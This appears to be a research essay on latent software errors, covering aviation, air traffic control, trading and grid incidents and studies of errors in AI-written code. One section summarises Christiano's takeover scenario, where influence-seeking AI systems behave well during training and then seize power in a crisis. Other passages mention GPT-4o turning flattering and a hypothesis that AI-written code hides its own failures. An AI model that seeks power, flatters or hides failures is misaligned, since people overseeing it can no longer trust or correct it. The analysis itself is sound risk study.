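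The unit's software contained an error that stopped it from recognising, after a restart, that the accelerometer was faulty. This made no difference for four years, until a second accelerometer failed in flight. The software then excluded the second one and started using the first again.

The error had been in every version of the software, but other functions suppressed its effect until a new version in December 1998. The manufacturers' tests never included a failure with high readings followed by a restart and a second failure. The pilots had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because the designers had expected redundancy to prevent the problem. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) uses the incident to warn about systems that hide their own faults.

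It helped that the flight computer compared the unit's readings with those of a backup unit and moderated its response. Boeing had kept this function even though, according to the ATSB, earlier analysis had indicated that the false readings it guarded against could not occur. Four weeks after the incident, US regulators ordered airlines to go back to the older software, in which the error had no effect. A corrected version followed in November.

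### One flight plan and two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut down within about 20 seconds of receiving a single plan. According to NATS, which runs it, the system had processed over 15 million plans without causing any delays since it entered use in September 2018.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan listed points along the route by short codes, such as DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Before the plan reached Britain, a European system added more points, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.

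The British software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the original plan, then tried Deauville, whose code is DVL. The software accepted Deauville because DVL was in the original plan, but in that plan the code meant Devil's Lake. The aircraft now seemed to leave Britain long before it arrived. The software shut down, as designed, to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same logic and shut down too.

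Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times, so NATS had to restrict flights. Automatic processing resumed after six hours, and NATS lifted the last restrictions three and a half hours later. It installed a permanent fix within three weeks. The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the shutdown, but the disruption affected over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

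### Blank fields at Google

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 came from a much newer error. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted, the error was in code that Google had added on 29 May to the system that checks requests to its cloud services. The code crashed when it processed a policy with certain fields left blank.

Google had released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release (report quoted in Willison, 2025). Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the system, and Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds. The checking service then crashed repeatedly in every region, and customers' requests failed.

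Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had a switch for turning off the faulty code ready within forty, according to Cyber Security News. The incident lasted three hours, according to Google Cloud's *RESOLVED* notice. Most regions recovered within two hours, but one in the central United States took longer because its database was overloaded.

| Incident | Error unnoticed for | Trigger | Harm | Recovery |
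|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines, 2005 | nearly 7 years after a new version exposed it | a second sensor failure after a restart | near-stall, safe landing | same flight; software replaced from 4 weeks later |
| UK air traffic control, 2023 | nearly 5 years | two places with the same code in an unusual route | over 700,000 people affected | 6 hours; last restrictions lifted after 9½ |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | 2 weeks | blank fields in a policy | failed requests worldwide | about 3 hours, longer in places |

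### Were the conditions dangerous?

The Malaysia Airlines case fits the theory best. A first fault went unrepaired because the aircraft had spares, and the error took effect only when a second part failed. In the other two cases, nothing dangerous was happening beforehand. The flight plan fully complied with international rules, and a policy update is routine. The failures became serious because one input could stop a whole service and every copy of the software responded in the same way. An error with a rare trigger can therefore do great harm even when there is no emergency beforehand.

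The backup in the air traffic case had its own machines, power and data feeds, so it protected well against broken hardware but not against an error in the logic it shared with the main system. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes a similar problem in aviation, based on a re-analysis of 18 incidents and accidents. The complexity of automated systems can hide connections between them, so that parts meant to back each other up fail together. The re-analysis also found that the automation sometimes misbehaved in busy phases of flight, when pilots had less time than expected to work out what was wrong.

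A false reading can also get past redundancy when only one unit is faulty. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes a Qantas Airbus A330 that was cruising at 37,000 feet in October 2008 when one of its three data units began sending incorrect values. Two minutes later, false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow caused the flight computers to pitch the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

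Large outages have continued since. Woods lists failures at Amazon's cloud service, Microsoft's Azure and the internet company Cloudflare within about a month in late 2025. On 20 October 2026, an external power disruption hit a data centre in Google's London region, and the region had problems for about six hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Losing power and moving work elsewhere severely tests protective functions, but a power cut can also interrupt a service whose software has no latent error.

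### Errors that never make the news

Collecting more cases like these can't show how dangerous a typical rare error is, because they are all selected for their serious consequences. Investigators write long reports about aircraft that nearly stall and airports that fill with stranded passengers. Nobody investigates a latent error that never causes a failure, or one that very rarely makes a report print in the wrong font.

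Rare triggers cause some disasters, but the claim that they cause worse failures on average is stronger. Suppose a program has 1,000 errors that each cause a failure once in 1,000 years. A failure costs £100 for 990 of them and £1 million for the other ten. The average failure then costs about £10,100, although 99 per cent of the errors are trivial. If errors that cause a failure every year cost £500 each time, failures from the rare errors cost about twenty times as much on average.

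Even so, the rare errors may not carry most of the risk. In this example, each rare error adds about £10 of expected harm a year, compared with £500 for each frequent one. Which group adds more in total depends on how many there are of each and how many of the frequent ones people have already removed.

To settle this question, we would need to know how often each error's trigger occurs and how much harm the resulting failure does, across a large and unselected set of errors. Adams's figures for IBM products cover only trigger rates, and Yuan and colleagues' data cover only harm. Yuan and colleagues also sampled randomly from failures that people had reported and developers considered serious, so their data leave out mild failures and errors that had not yet caused a failure.

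Some of their other results come closer to an unselected sample of errors, because they come from Aspirator, a program the researchers wrote to search code for crude mistakes in error handlers, whether or not those mistakes had ever caused trouble. It raised 615 warnings in nine systems with 36,745 handlers. The researchers judged that 121 were errors that could cause a failure and 115 were false alarms, but they could not tell what the other 379 would do. They reported 171 cases to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143, rejected 17, and had not yet responded to the rest. Many latent errors in protective code may therefore be harmless, but even the people who find them often can't tell which ones are.

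The Malaysia Airlines investigation contains another small piece of unselected evidence. The manufacturer searched all its service records and found four other units of the same type in which two accelerometers had failed. Reportedly, none had produced false readings. Most accelerometers read zero when they fail, but the one that failed in 2001 gave a high reading. Of the five known double failures, only the one that caused a dangerous event led to an investigation.

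There is good evidence that errors in protective functions cause worse failures than other errors, at least in large distributed systems. IBM's figures also support this, and the theory gives reasons to expect it in other kinds of systems. There is much less evidence that errors with rare triggers are worse in general, because many of them don't involve protection.

### Creating the dangerous condition on purpose

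Optimists about latent errors can reply that engineers don't have to wait for an emergency to find them. They can switch off the mains on a calm day, run drills, or use fault injection, which means deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. If they do this often enough, they regularly test the system under conditions that would otherwise be rare.

Yuan and colleagues' results support this reply more than one might expect. Although the failures they studied typically happened on large clusters, 98 per cent could occur with three machines or fewer. Developers could have reproduced 77 per cent with a unit test, a short program that exercises one part of the code. Aspirator checked each system in less than 15 seconds without running the code. In the four programs it could read, it would have caught the errors behind a third of the catastrophic failures.

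Hadoop's developers already used a fault injection tool, but it had probably missed the failures in the sample. Many of these failures needed a rare series of events to put the system into an unusual state before an injected fault could bring it down. Yuan and colleagues instead recommend working backwards from each error handler to build a test that reaches it.

This helps only if the programmer has understood what the handler should do. About a third of the catastrophic failures involved complex errors in situations the developers had not foreseen. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was damaged. The storage system accepted these reports without checking them, marked good data as unrecoverable and made it unavailable to everyone. A test written by the same developers would probably have used one damaged block, and the handler would have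 passed.

NATS similarly says that the combination of conditions in the flight plan would have been extremely difficult to predict. That may be true of the exact combination, but the industry knew that different points could share a code, and the Civil Aviation Authority review estimates that over 3,000 worldwide do. A simpler test, such as sending both systems any plan that neither could process, would also have shown that one plan could stop all automatic processing. But since shutting down was the intended response, testers might have recorded the test as a success.

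Large-scale conditions are harder to reproduce in a test. Google could have tried blank fields in a small trial, and its own report says that switching the feature on gradually would have caught the error. But a small trial might not have revealed the database overload that delayed recovery in one region. Similarly, forty towns can't cut off their own electricity, roads and telephones to find out how they would cope with a regional storm.

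Testing can also introduce faults. If a technician forgets to reconnect the diesel pump after one test in 200, this adds about 0.5 percentage points to the chance that the pump fails when needed, however often the tests take place. That would be slightly more than the 0.4 per cent chance of failure from ordinary breakdowns with monthly tests.

Finally, a test may cover only part of the job. Suppose the waterworks starts the diesel engine every month but never checks whether water reaches the tank, and so misses one breakdown in ten. The missed breakdowns accumulate. Over ten years, the average chance that the pump fails when the town needs it is about 5 per cent, roughly the same as with a complete test once a year.

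## Is there time to correct an error once it shows?

Some errors that tests and drills miss show up in use, and the harm then depends on how quickly somebody can respond. If the waterworks' tank holds a day's supply and an engineer can start the diesel pump by hand within six hours, the town doesn't run out of water when the wrong address comes to light. If the nearest engineer is three days away, the town goes without water for two days.

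Suppose that harm begins *B* hours after a failure and then builds up by *v* an hour until somebody stops it after *C* hours. Then

harm = *v* × (*C* − *B*) if *C* is greater than *B*, and otherwise zero

*C* is at most the correction time. It can be much shorter, because a stopgap such as starting the pump by hand may end the harm long before anyone repairs the program.

The formula applies when harm builds up steadily, but some failures spread. A failure that does one unit of harm a minute has done 60 units after an hour and 120 after two. A failure that starts on one machine and doubles its reach every ten minutes has affected 64 machines after an hour and 4,096 after two. Responding within an hour gives similar results in both cases, but a second hour's delay does far more harm when the failure spreads.

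### A repair that arrived a day late

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery should have tracked the missile but didn't. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

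The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to convert this count into another form, and the conversion was slightly inexact. The error grew with running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.34 seconds after a hundred. Scuds fly at about five times the speed of sound, so after a hundred hours the radar was searching nearly 700 metres from the right place. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, shooting at aircraft and running for only a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days.

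Users noticed the error two weeks before the attack. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office released corrected software five days later. The software then took ten days to reach Dhahran because wartime transport was hard to arrange, and it arrived the day after the attack.

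There was also a much quicker remedy. Switching the computer off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so crews only needed to know how often to do it. The Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, and a shift of 20 per cent in eight hours implies 50 per cent in about twenty. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the Israeli data to work this out. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant, because it presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. (Even with an accurate clock, it might have tracked the Scud and still missed.)

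### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes a much faster failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

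In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept trading without recording that it had already filled the orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

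Staff received the first warning at 8.01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. It was one of 97 emails from an internal system that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed an enormous position building up in one account as trading began. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

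Knight had already had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the firm fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which METR examined in an August 2026 report, OpenAI similarly stopped an early problem without understanding it.

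### No alarms, so no problem

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. It began in Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy relied on software to alert them when equipment failed. Shortly after 14:14, the software stalled while processing an alarm. The operators' screens then showed no new alarms, just as they would have if the grid had been working normally, and the operators got no warning that the alarm software had stopped.

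At 14:41 the main server failed and a backup took over. The stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff didn't ask the control room whether they were working again.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and each loss put more load on the lines that remained. People at a neighbouring utility and a nuclear plant phoned to report signs of trouble. At 15:19 a FirstEnergy operator told the neighbouring utility that he saw no problem, because he had received no alarms.

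At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong. They discussed restarting the whole computer system, which turned out to be the only way to bring back the alarms. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. At 16:06 another major line shut down, and within minutes the blackout was spreading far beyond Ohio.

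Investigators' simulations suggest that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06. Its operators had the authority to do this but didn't realise they were in an emergency. The US-Canadian task force concluded that the blackout was preventable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

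The software error was only part of the cause. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American Electric Reliability Council, blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including their failure to keep trees away from the lines. It doesn't accept "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, though not in the same way.

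### Stopping the harm without finding the cause

| Failure | First warning | Time left | Possible stopgap | Why nobody used it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Israeli data | 14 days until the attack | restart the computer every few hours | crews didn't know how often to restart |
| Knight Capital | automatic emails | 89 minutes until trading began | disconnect the router | staff didn't read the emails and had no rule for disconnecting |
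| 2003 blackout | a neighbour's call about a line at 14:32 | 94 minutes until the blackout spread | cut off some customers | operators thought the grid was sound |

In each case, people had time to limit the harm without understanding the cause, even if they could not have repaired the error. An optimist can fairly conclude that better training and clearer rules would have been enough. These cases are also famous because the response came too late. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within a day, before it could fully explain the fault.

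However, stopgaps do harm too, and it is easier to see afterwards that one was worthwhile. Suppose that cutting off a city's power for an hour does one unit of harm and a regional blackout does 500. Operators should then cut the power whenever the chance of a blackout is above 1 in 500. But if they act when the chance is only slightly higher than that, nearly all the power cuts will turn out to be unnecessary, and their employer may not let them continue.

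### Christiano's crisis

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the relatively optimistic researchers AI Impacts interviewed, considers what could happen once much of society runs on AI. The second half is about influence-seeking systems, which try to gain and keep power. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. Training might not weed out an influence-seeking system, because it would also perform well in order to gain influence.

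In Christiano's scenario, such systems make themselves useful at first. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. People know there is some wider risk, but they can't easily measure it and reducing it may be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning before doing much. But "if we do well about nipping small failures in the bud", Christiano writes, there may be no medium-sized warnings.

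Meanwhile, automation spreads until society could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have a stronger incentive to hold power after a collapse than to keep cooperating with people. Christiano expects the collapse to come in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then and the shock could also set off the collapse. A few systems would respond badly, making conditions stranger for other systems, which would then fail too. Frightened people would probably make further mistakes.

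The scenario assumes that researchers have failed to make AI systems try to do what people want. In the comments on the post, Christiano writes that in his median outcome researchers succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The same crisis with only mistakes

Much of this argument also applies to AI systems that have no wish for power and merely contain latent errors.

| Step in Christiano's argument | Does it hold if the systems only contain mistakes? |
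|---|---|
| People fix small failures and automate more | Yes, since a system can earn trust while it contains latent errors |
| Medium-sized warnings may never come | Less likely, because errors don't wait for a good moment |
| Society becomes unable to cope without automation | Yes |
| Systems stop cooperating once a collapse would favour them | No |
| The collapse comes during a crisis | Partly, because a crisis triggers errors and slows repairs |
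| Failures spread from one system to others | Yes, as they did between power lines in 2003 |
| People can't get rid of the systems afterwards | No, or only for practical reasons |

The lack of a motive matters most for the warnings. A moderate storm will trigger some of the errors that a severe storm would, and people can then repair them. After *n* years, the remaining errors tend to need worse conditions than any so far. If crises follow the same pattern every year and the years are independent, the chance that next year brings the worst crisis yet is 1/(*n* + 1), the same as the chance of a first failure after *n* good years in Littlewood and Strigini's formula. After twenty years this is about 5 per cent, which is fairly reassuring if people keep using the same software for that long. But for new software *n* is zero, and its first crisis is bound to be the worst it has encountered. If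 developers replace their AI systems and the work those systems produced every year or two, *n* stays small. Experience with one version helps with the next only where the two have similar errors.

A crisis that triggers an error also tends to delay its correction. The war delayed the Patriot's new software, and the strain on the grid made FirstEnergy's staff afraid to restart their computers.

Recovery should be easier if the systems only make mistakes than if they also seek influence. For Christiano, the key difference between his scenario and a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them. A program that is only faulty doesn't resist being replaced, so the damage would be permanent only if the crisis destroyed something needed for rebuilding, or if people had lost the knowledge to manage without the failed systems.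 *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a later talk by Christiano, makes the second possibility more plausible. He says people now often have to understand an AI system quite well to deploy it, but they are likely to automate this work too. If they do, few people may be able to trace an error when their AI tools are also failing. Still, mistakes alone seem more likely to cause a very serious disaster than a permanent loss of control.

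### Would many AI systems fail together?

Such a disaster requires many systems to fail at about the same time. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each fail on 1 per cent of days and need repair after each failure. If they fail independently, about 100 fail on a typical day and hardly ever more than 130, so a team that can repair 130 a day will keep up. If they all fail on the same day, once every hundred days, the average is still 100 a day, but the team needs 77 days to repair them all.

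Hägele and colleagues found that AI errors become less consistent the longer a model reasons, which offers some support for the more hopeful case. To check whether harder questions explained this, they collected many answers to each question and divided them into those with shorter and longer reasoning. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter, but its errors were substantially less consistent. They found the same when they compared shorter and longer series of actions on the same programming task.

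But the study measures how one model's answers to the same question vary, which is different from whether many systems fail together in a crisis. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong. If all questions are equally hard for it, two independent attempts at the same question will both be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If it always fails on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, both attempts will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. In general,

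chance that both are wrong = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate between questions

In an intermediate case, half of the model's mistakes come from the 5 per cent of questions it always gets wrong, and the other half are scattered evenly over the rest. Both attempts will then be wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time, which is five times as often as if all questions were equally hard. In a crisis, everybody may have to ask unusually hard questions on the same day.

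There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the study. Bias is meaningful only where there is a right answer, so for open-ended safety questions the researchers could measure how much the answers varied but not how biased they were. A system may also pursue a consistent goal in different ways, so inconsistent answers to exam questions may be weak evidence about its goals.

The study also found that combining several attempts makes the remaining errors more consistent. If a system averages *k* independent numerical answers, its squared error is

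bias² + variance/*k*

For instance, if bias² is 1 and the variance is 9, then 90 per cent of the error is inconsistent. Averaging nine answers reduces the total error from 10 to 2, but half of what remains is bias, which affects everyone who uses the same model in the same way.

Developers can add other safeguards and hope that they fail at different times. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this matters with an example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten will fail at once only one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide. Even a weak connection between the failures greatly increases the risk. If something defeats all ten safeguards on one occasion in a hundred, the chance of total failure is about 1 per cent, 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

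Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI alignment techniques fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many, but not all, of their weaknesses. One condition is that developers can't or won't accept the drawbacks of safety, such as poorer performance. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover ordinary mistakes in code or research, but pressure to save money could weaken checks for those too.

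They also argue that a less reliable safeguard may be worth more if it fails at different times from the others. Suppose a company's first check misses 5 per cent of errors. A second check that misses the same 5 per cent adds nothing, but one that misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, reduces the share that gets through to 1 per cent.

If many companies rely on the same few models, a weakness in one model can affect them all at once. Random mistakes are less likely to coincide, unless companies copy each other's answers. Neither paper settles how often models from different developers go wrong on the same problem.

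### Ways of buying time

Releasing software in stages gives time to correct an error only if something triggers the error during an early stage. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the orders the code was meant to handle arrived only on 1 August, so the error did not show during the earlier stages. Google's staged release of faulty code in 2025 failed to reveal the fault for a similar reason.

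Rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, works when that version is sound and still available. At Knight, the earlier version contained the dangerous routine, so removing the new code made matters worse. Rolling back also can't undo what a program has already done, such as buying several billion dollars' worth of shares.

A manual fallback gives people more time by keeping some of the service going, and how much time depends on its capacity. When UK air traffic control lost its automatic system in 2023, staff could enter less than a tenth of the usual number of flight plans by hand. People also need to know that the automatic system has failed, and they need practice in working without it. If FirstEnergy's operators had known that their alarms had failed, they could have checked the grid, though slowly, by going through many separate screens. They had learned mostly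 on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies. Christiano doubts that people could withstand a widespread failure of automation without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on it.

If forty towns buy their software from four suppliers instead of one, each failure affects ten towns instead of forty, but four times as many suppliers can fail. If all suppliers are equally reliable and the harm is proportional to the number of towns affected, the expected harm is the same. Using several suppliers helps when a large failure is disproportionately bad. If the harm grows with the square of the number of towns affected, for example because towns can no longer send each other water, four independent suppliers reduce the expected harm by three quarters. This assumes that the suppliers don't share the same error and that those still working can cope with the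 extra demand, which the remaining power lines could not do in 2003.

Slow adoption may give people the most time to correct errors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people adopt AI slowly in areas where safety is critical. If they are right, many errors should come to light while people can still manage without the new system. Suppose a hospital takes ten years to switch over completely to an AI system. It has a 63 per cent chance of meeting a once-in-ten-years trigger while it can still fall back on the old system. For a once-in-a-century trigger, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

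Adoption may also speed up in an emergency, when people have good reasons to accept more risk. The Patriot had never been used against Scuds before the Gulf War. During the war, the Army relied on it to protect cities and bases, and changed its software six times.

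## What happens to errors in code written by AI?

Many programmers have adopted AI quickly, which leaves people less time to find errors in AI-written code before it is widely used. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of code changes that one software company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent between mid-2025 and April 2026. Most AI-written code is too new for anybody to know how it will behave in a rare crisis, but researchers can already examine what AI puts into programs and how much of it people later remove.

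### Half a million warnings

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each commit's record named one of five AI assistants as an author or co-author. The researchers ran static analysis tools, which check code without running it, on the versions of the changed files from before and after each commit. They counted a warning as an issue introduced by the commit if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed.

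The tools found 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3 per cent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0 per cent were correctness issues, which can make a program fail, and 4.7 per cent were possible security weaknesses. About 91 per cent of the commits introduced no issue that the tools could detect. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

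The researchers were able to track 464,900 of the issues to the latest version of each project, where 22.7 per cent were still present.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If programmers removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. If the issues in the youngest group were a month and a half old on average, a steady rate that left 21.3 per cent of them would leave about one in 10,000 after nine months. The actual figure was 22.8 per cent. Perhaps people and their tools remove most issues within weeks, and the rest stay because they bother nobody. The age groups also come from different projects and versions of the assistants, so age may not explain the pattern at all.

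Some of the paper's examples fit the first explanation. In Intel's librealsense project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer added the definition about three weeks later. In another project, an assistant called Devin used a variable that didn't exist, and the repair took 42 days. But a web request that Devin wrote without a time limit in December 2024 was still there when the researchers checked. The request works as long as the other server responds, but may wait forever if it doesn't.

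These figures can't show whether AI writes worse code than people, who might leave just as many issues behind. Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, because programmers often use AI without recording it. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, they judged about 14 per cent to be false alarms and found that the software had misclassified about 15 per cent as surviving or removed. Issues in deleted files counted as resolved even if nobody had noticed them.

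Issues also differ from failures. The 28,931 correctness issues came from only 1,650 commits, about one in 180, and 82 per cent of the issues were undefined names. A program normally stops with an error message when it reaches an undefined name, so its users will probably find the mistake once that line runs.

### A failure that looks like success

Sometimes, though, other code hides the message. When a Python program runs into a problem such as an undefined name or a missing file, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless an error handler catches it. The most common Python issue in Liu and colleagues' data was a handler that catches too many kinds of exception. They counted 41,374, or 14.9 per cent of all Python issues.

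Suppose the waterworks asks an AI assistant for a routine that reads the water level in the tank, and the assistant writes this:

```python
def tank_level():
    try:
        return read_sensor()
    except Exception:
        return 0.5   # half full
```

While the sensor works, the routine returns the sensor's reading. If the sensor's cable breaks, `read_sensor()` raises an exception, and the last two lines catch it and report that the tank is half full. The nightly program then pumps in half a tank of water, which is about right on most nights. People in the town may not notice the error until a hot week, when they use much more water.

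Without the handler, the program would have stopped on the first night with a message about the sensor. The handler doesn't change how often the cable breaks, but it makes the failure silent by catching the exception. In the earlier model, *q* falls from nearly one to nearly zero. The handler would also hide a programming mistake. If `read_sensor()` contained an undefined name, the routine would report a half-full tank from the first day.

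Keeping a program running after an error can be the right choice. The waterworks may well prefer pumping based on a guess to no pumping, provided the program also sounds an alarm, and some of the 41,374 handlers may do something similar. People also wrote bad handlers long before AI did, as Yuan and colleagues' study of catastrophic failures shows, so the question is whether AI writes more of them.

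Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, suggests that training could favour code that hides its failures. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings, and people are likely to rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns a plausible wrong answer. Users' ratings probably helped to make GPT-4o flattering in much the same way.

Parris tested the idea with his own scanner, which looks for code that swallows exceptions, reports success after a failed operation, or follows similar patterns. He compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 attributed to people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 high-severity findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.8. The AI group had more in each of the three languages he tested. Exception handling accounted for 263 findings in the AI group and 185 in the human group.

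This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Parris is the paper's only author, and he designed the checks to fit his hypothesis. He didn't match the files by what the programs were for, and some kinds of program need more error handlers. In his earlier comparison of 300 files with 300, the difference was smaller (0.267 against 0.203) and almost absent in Python. However, the scanner doesn't simply favour people, since it found more unsupervised background tasks in the human files (96 against 80) and several other checks were about equal. Parris proposes testing his explanation by comparing models with and without training on people's ratings. It would also help if somebody else repeated the file comparison with a different scanner.

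*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 programmers and researchers who use AI for coding. The respondents found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The ones they found hard to diagnose included misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases (unusual inputs or conditions), which more closely resemble the mistakes human developers make.

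Such errors matter more if nobody reads the code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews a style of programming in which people tell an AI system what they want and check the result by running it. Use is then practically the only check, and a program that catches exceptions without reporting them will often pass it.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

The results from He and colleagues are more encouraging. They followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the program. The average developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

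The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers would probably have had to undo more of their work if AI had filled the product with obvious errors. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

This is fairly good evidence about errors that show up quickly. But people usually revert a faulty change only after noticing something is wrong, so, as with retractions, a flat revert rate may mean that people are catching a smaller share of the errors.

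Suppose that before AI, 10 in every 100 changes contained an error, and developers noticed and reverted half of those. With AI, 20 in every 100 contain an error, and developers notice and revert a quarter of them. The revert rate is 5 per cent in both cases, but the number of unnoticed errors per 100 changes has risen from 5 to 15. If output also doubles, developers add 30 unnoticed errors in the time they used to add 5.

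People at the company may have been noticing less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The change may not be limited to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in the public code of 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines have fallen since early 2024, for changes with and without traceable AI use.

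He and colleagues also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old errors or new ones from AI. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they warn that their measures miss many defects and incidents. The whole company was producing about three times as many changes as in early 2025, so even if AI-written code is exactly as good as the code it replaced, the company was probably adding latent errors about three times as fast.

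Outages are hard to miss, but to attribute one to AI, an investigator would have to establish both that AI wrote the faulty lines and that a person would have been less likely to make the same mistake. The comparison is needed because where AI writes 90 per cent of the changes, most new errors will come from AI even if it makes half as many mistakes per change as people do.

### Finding errors by reading

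AI can also look for errors before anything triggers them. In ArchiveBox, one of the projects in Liu and colleagues' study, Claude Code wrote a handler that ignored every error in reading a certain file. Somebody fixed it within hours, in response to comments from "cubic-dev-ai", according to the fix's title. This was apparently an AI reviewer. With luck, a reviewer like this could have found the wrong pump address at the waterworks without a power cut.

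The curl project shows how well this works on an old program. Curl transfers data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it for almost thirty years. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) says it has perhaps thirty billion installations. If use reveals the errors that matter, curl should have few of them left.

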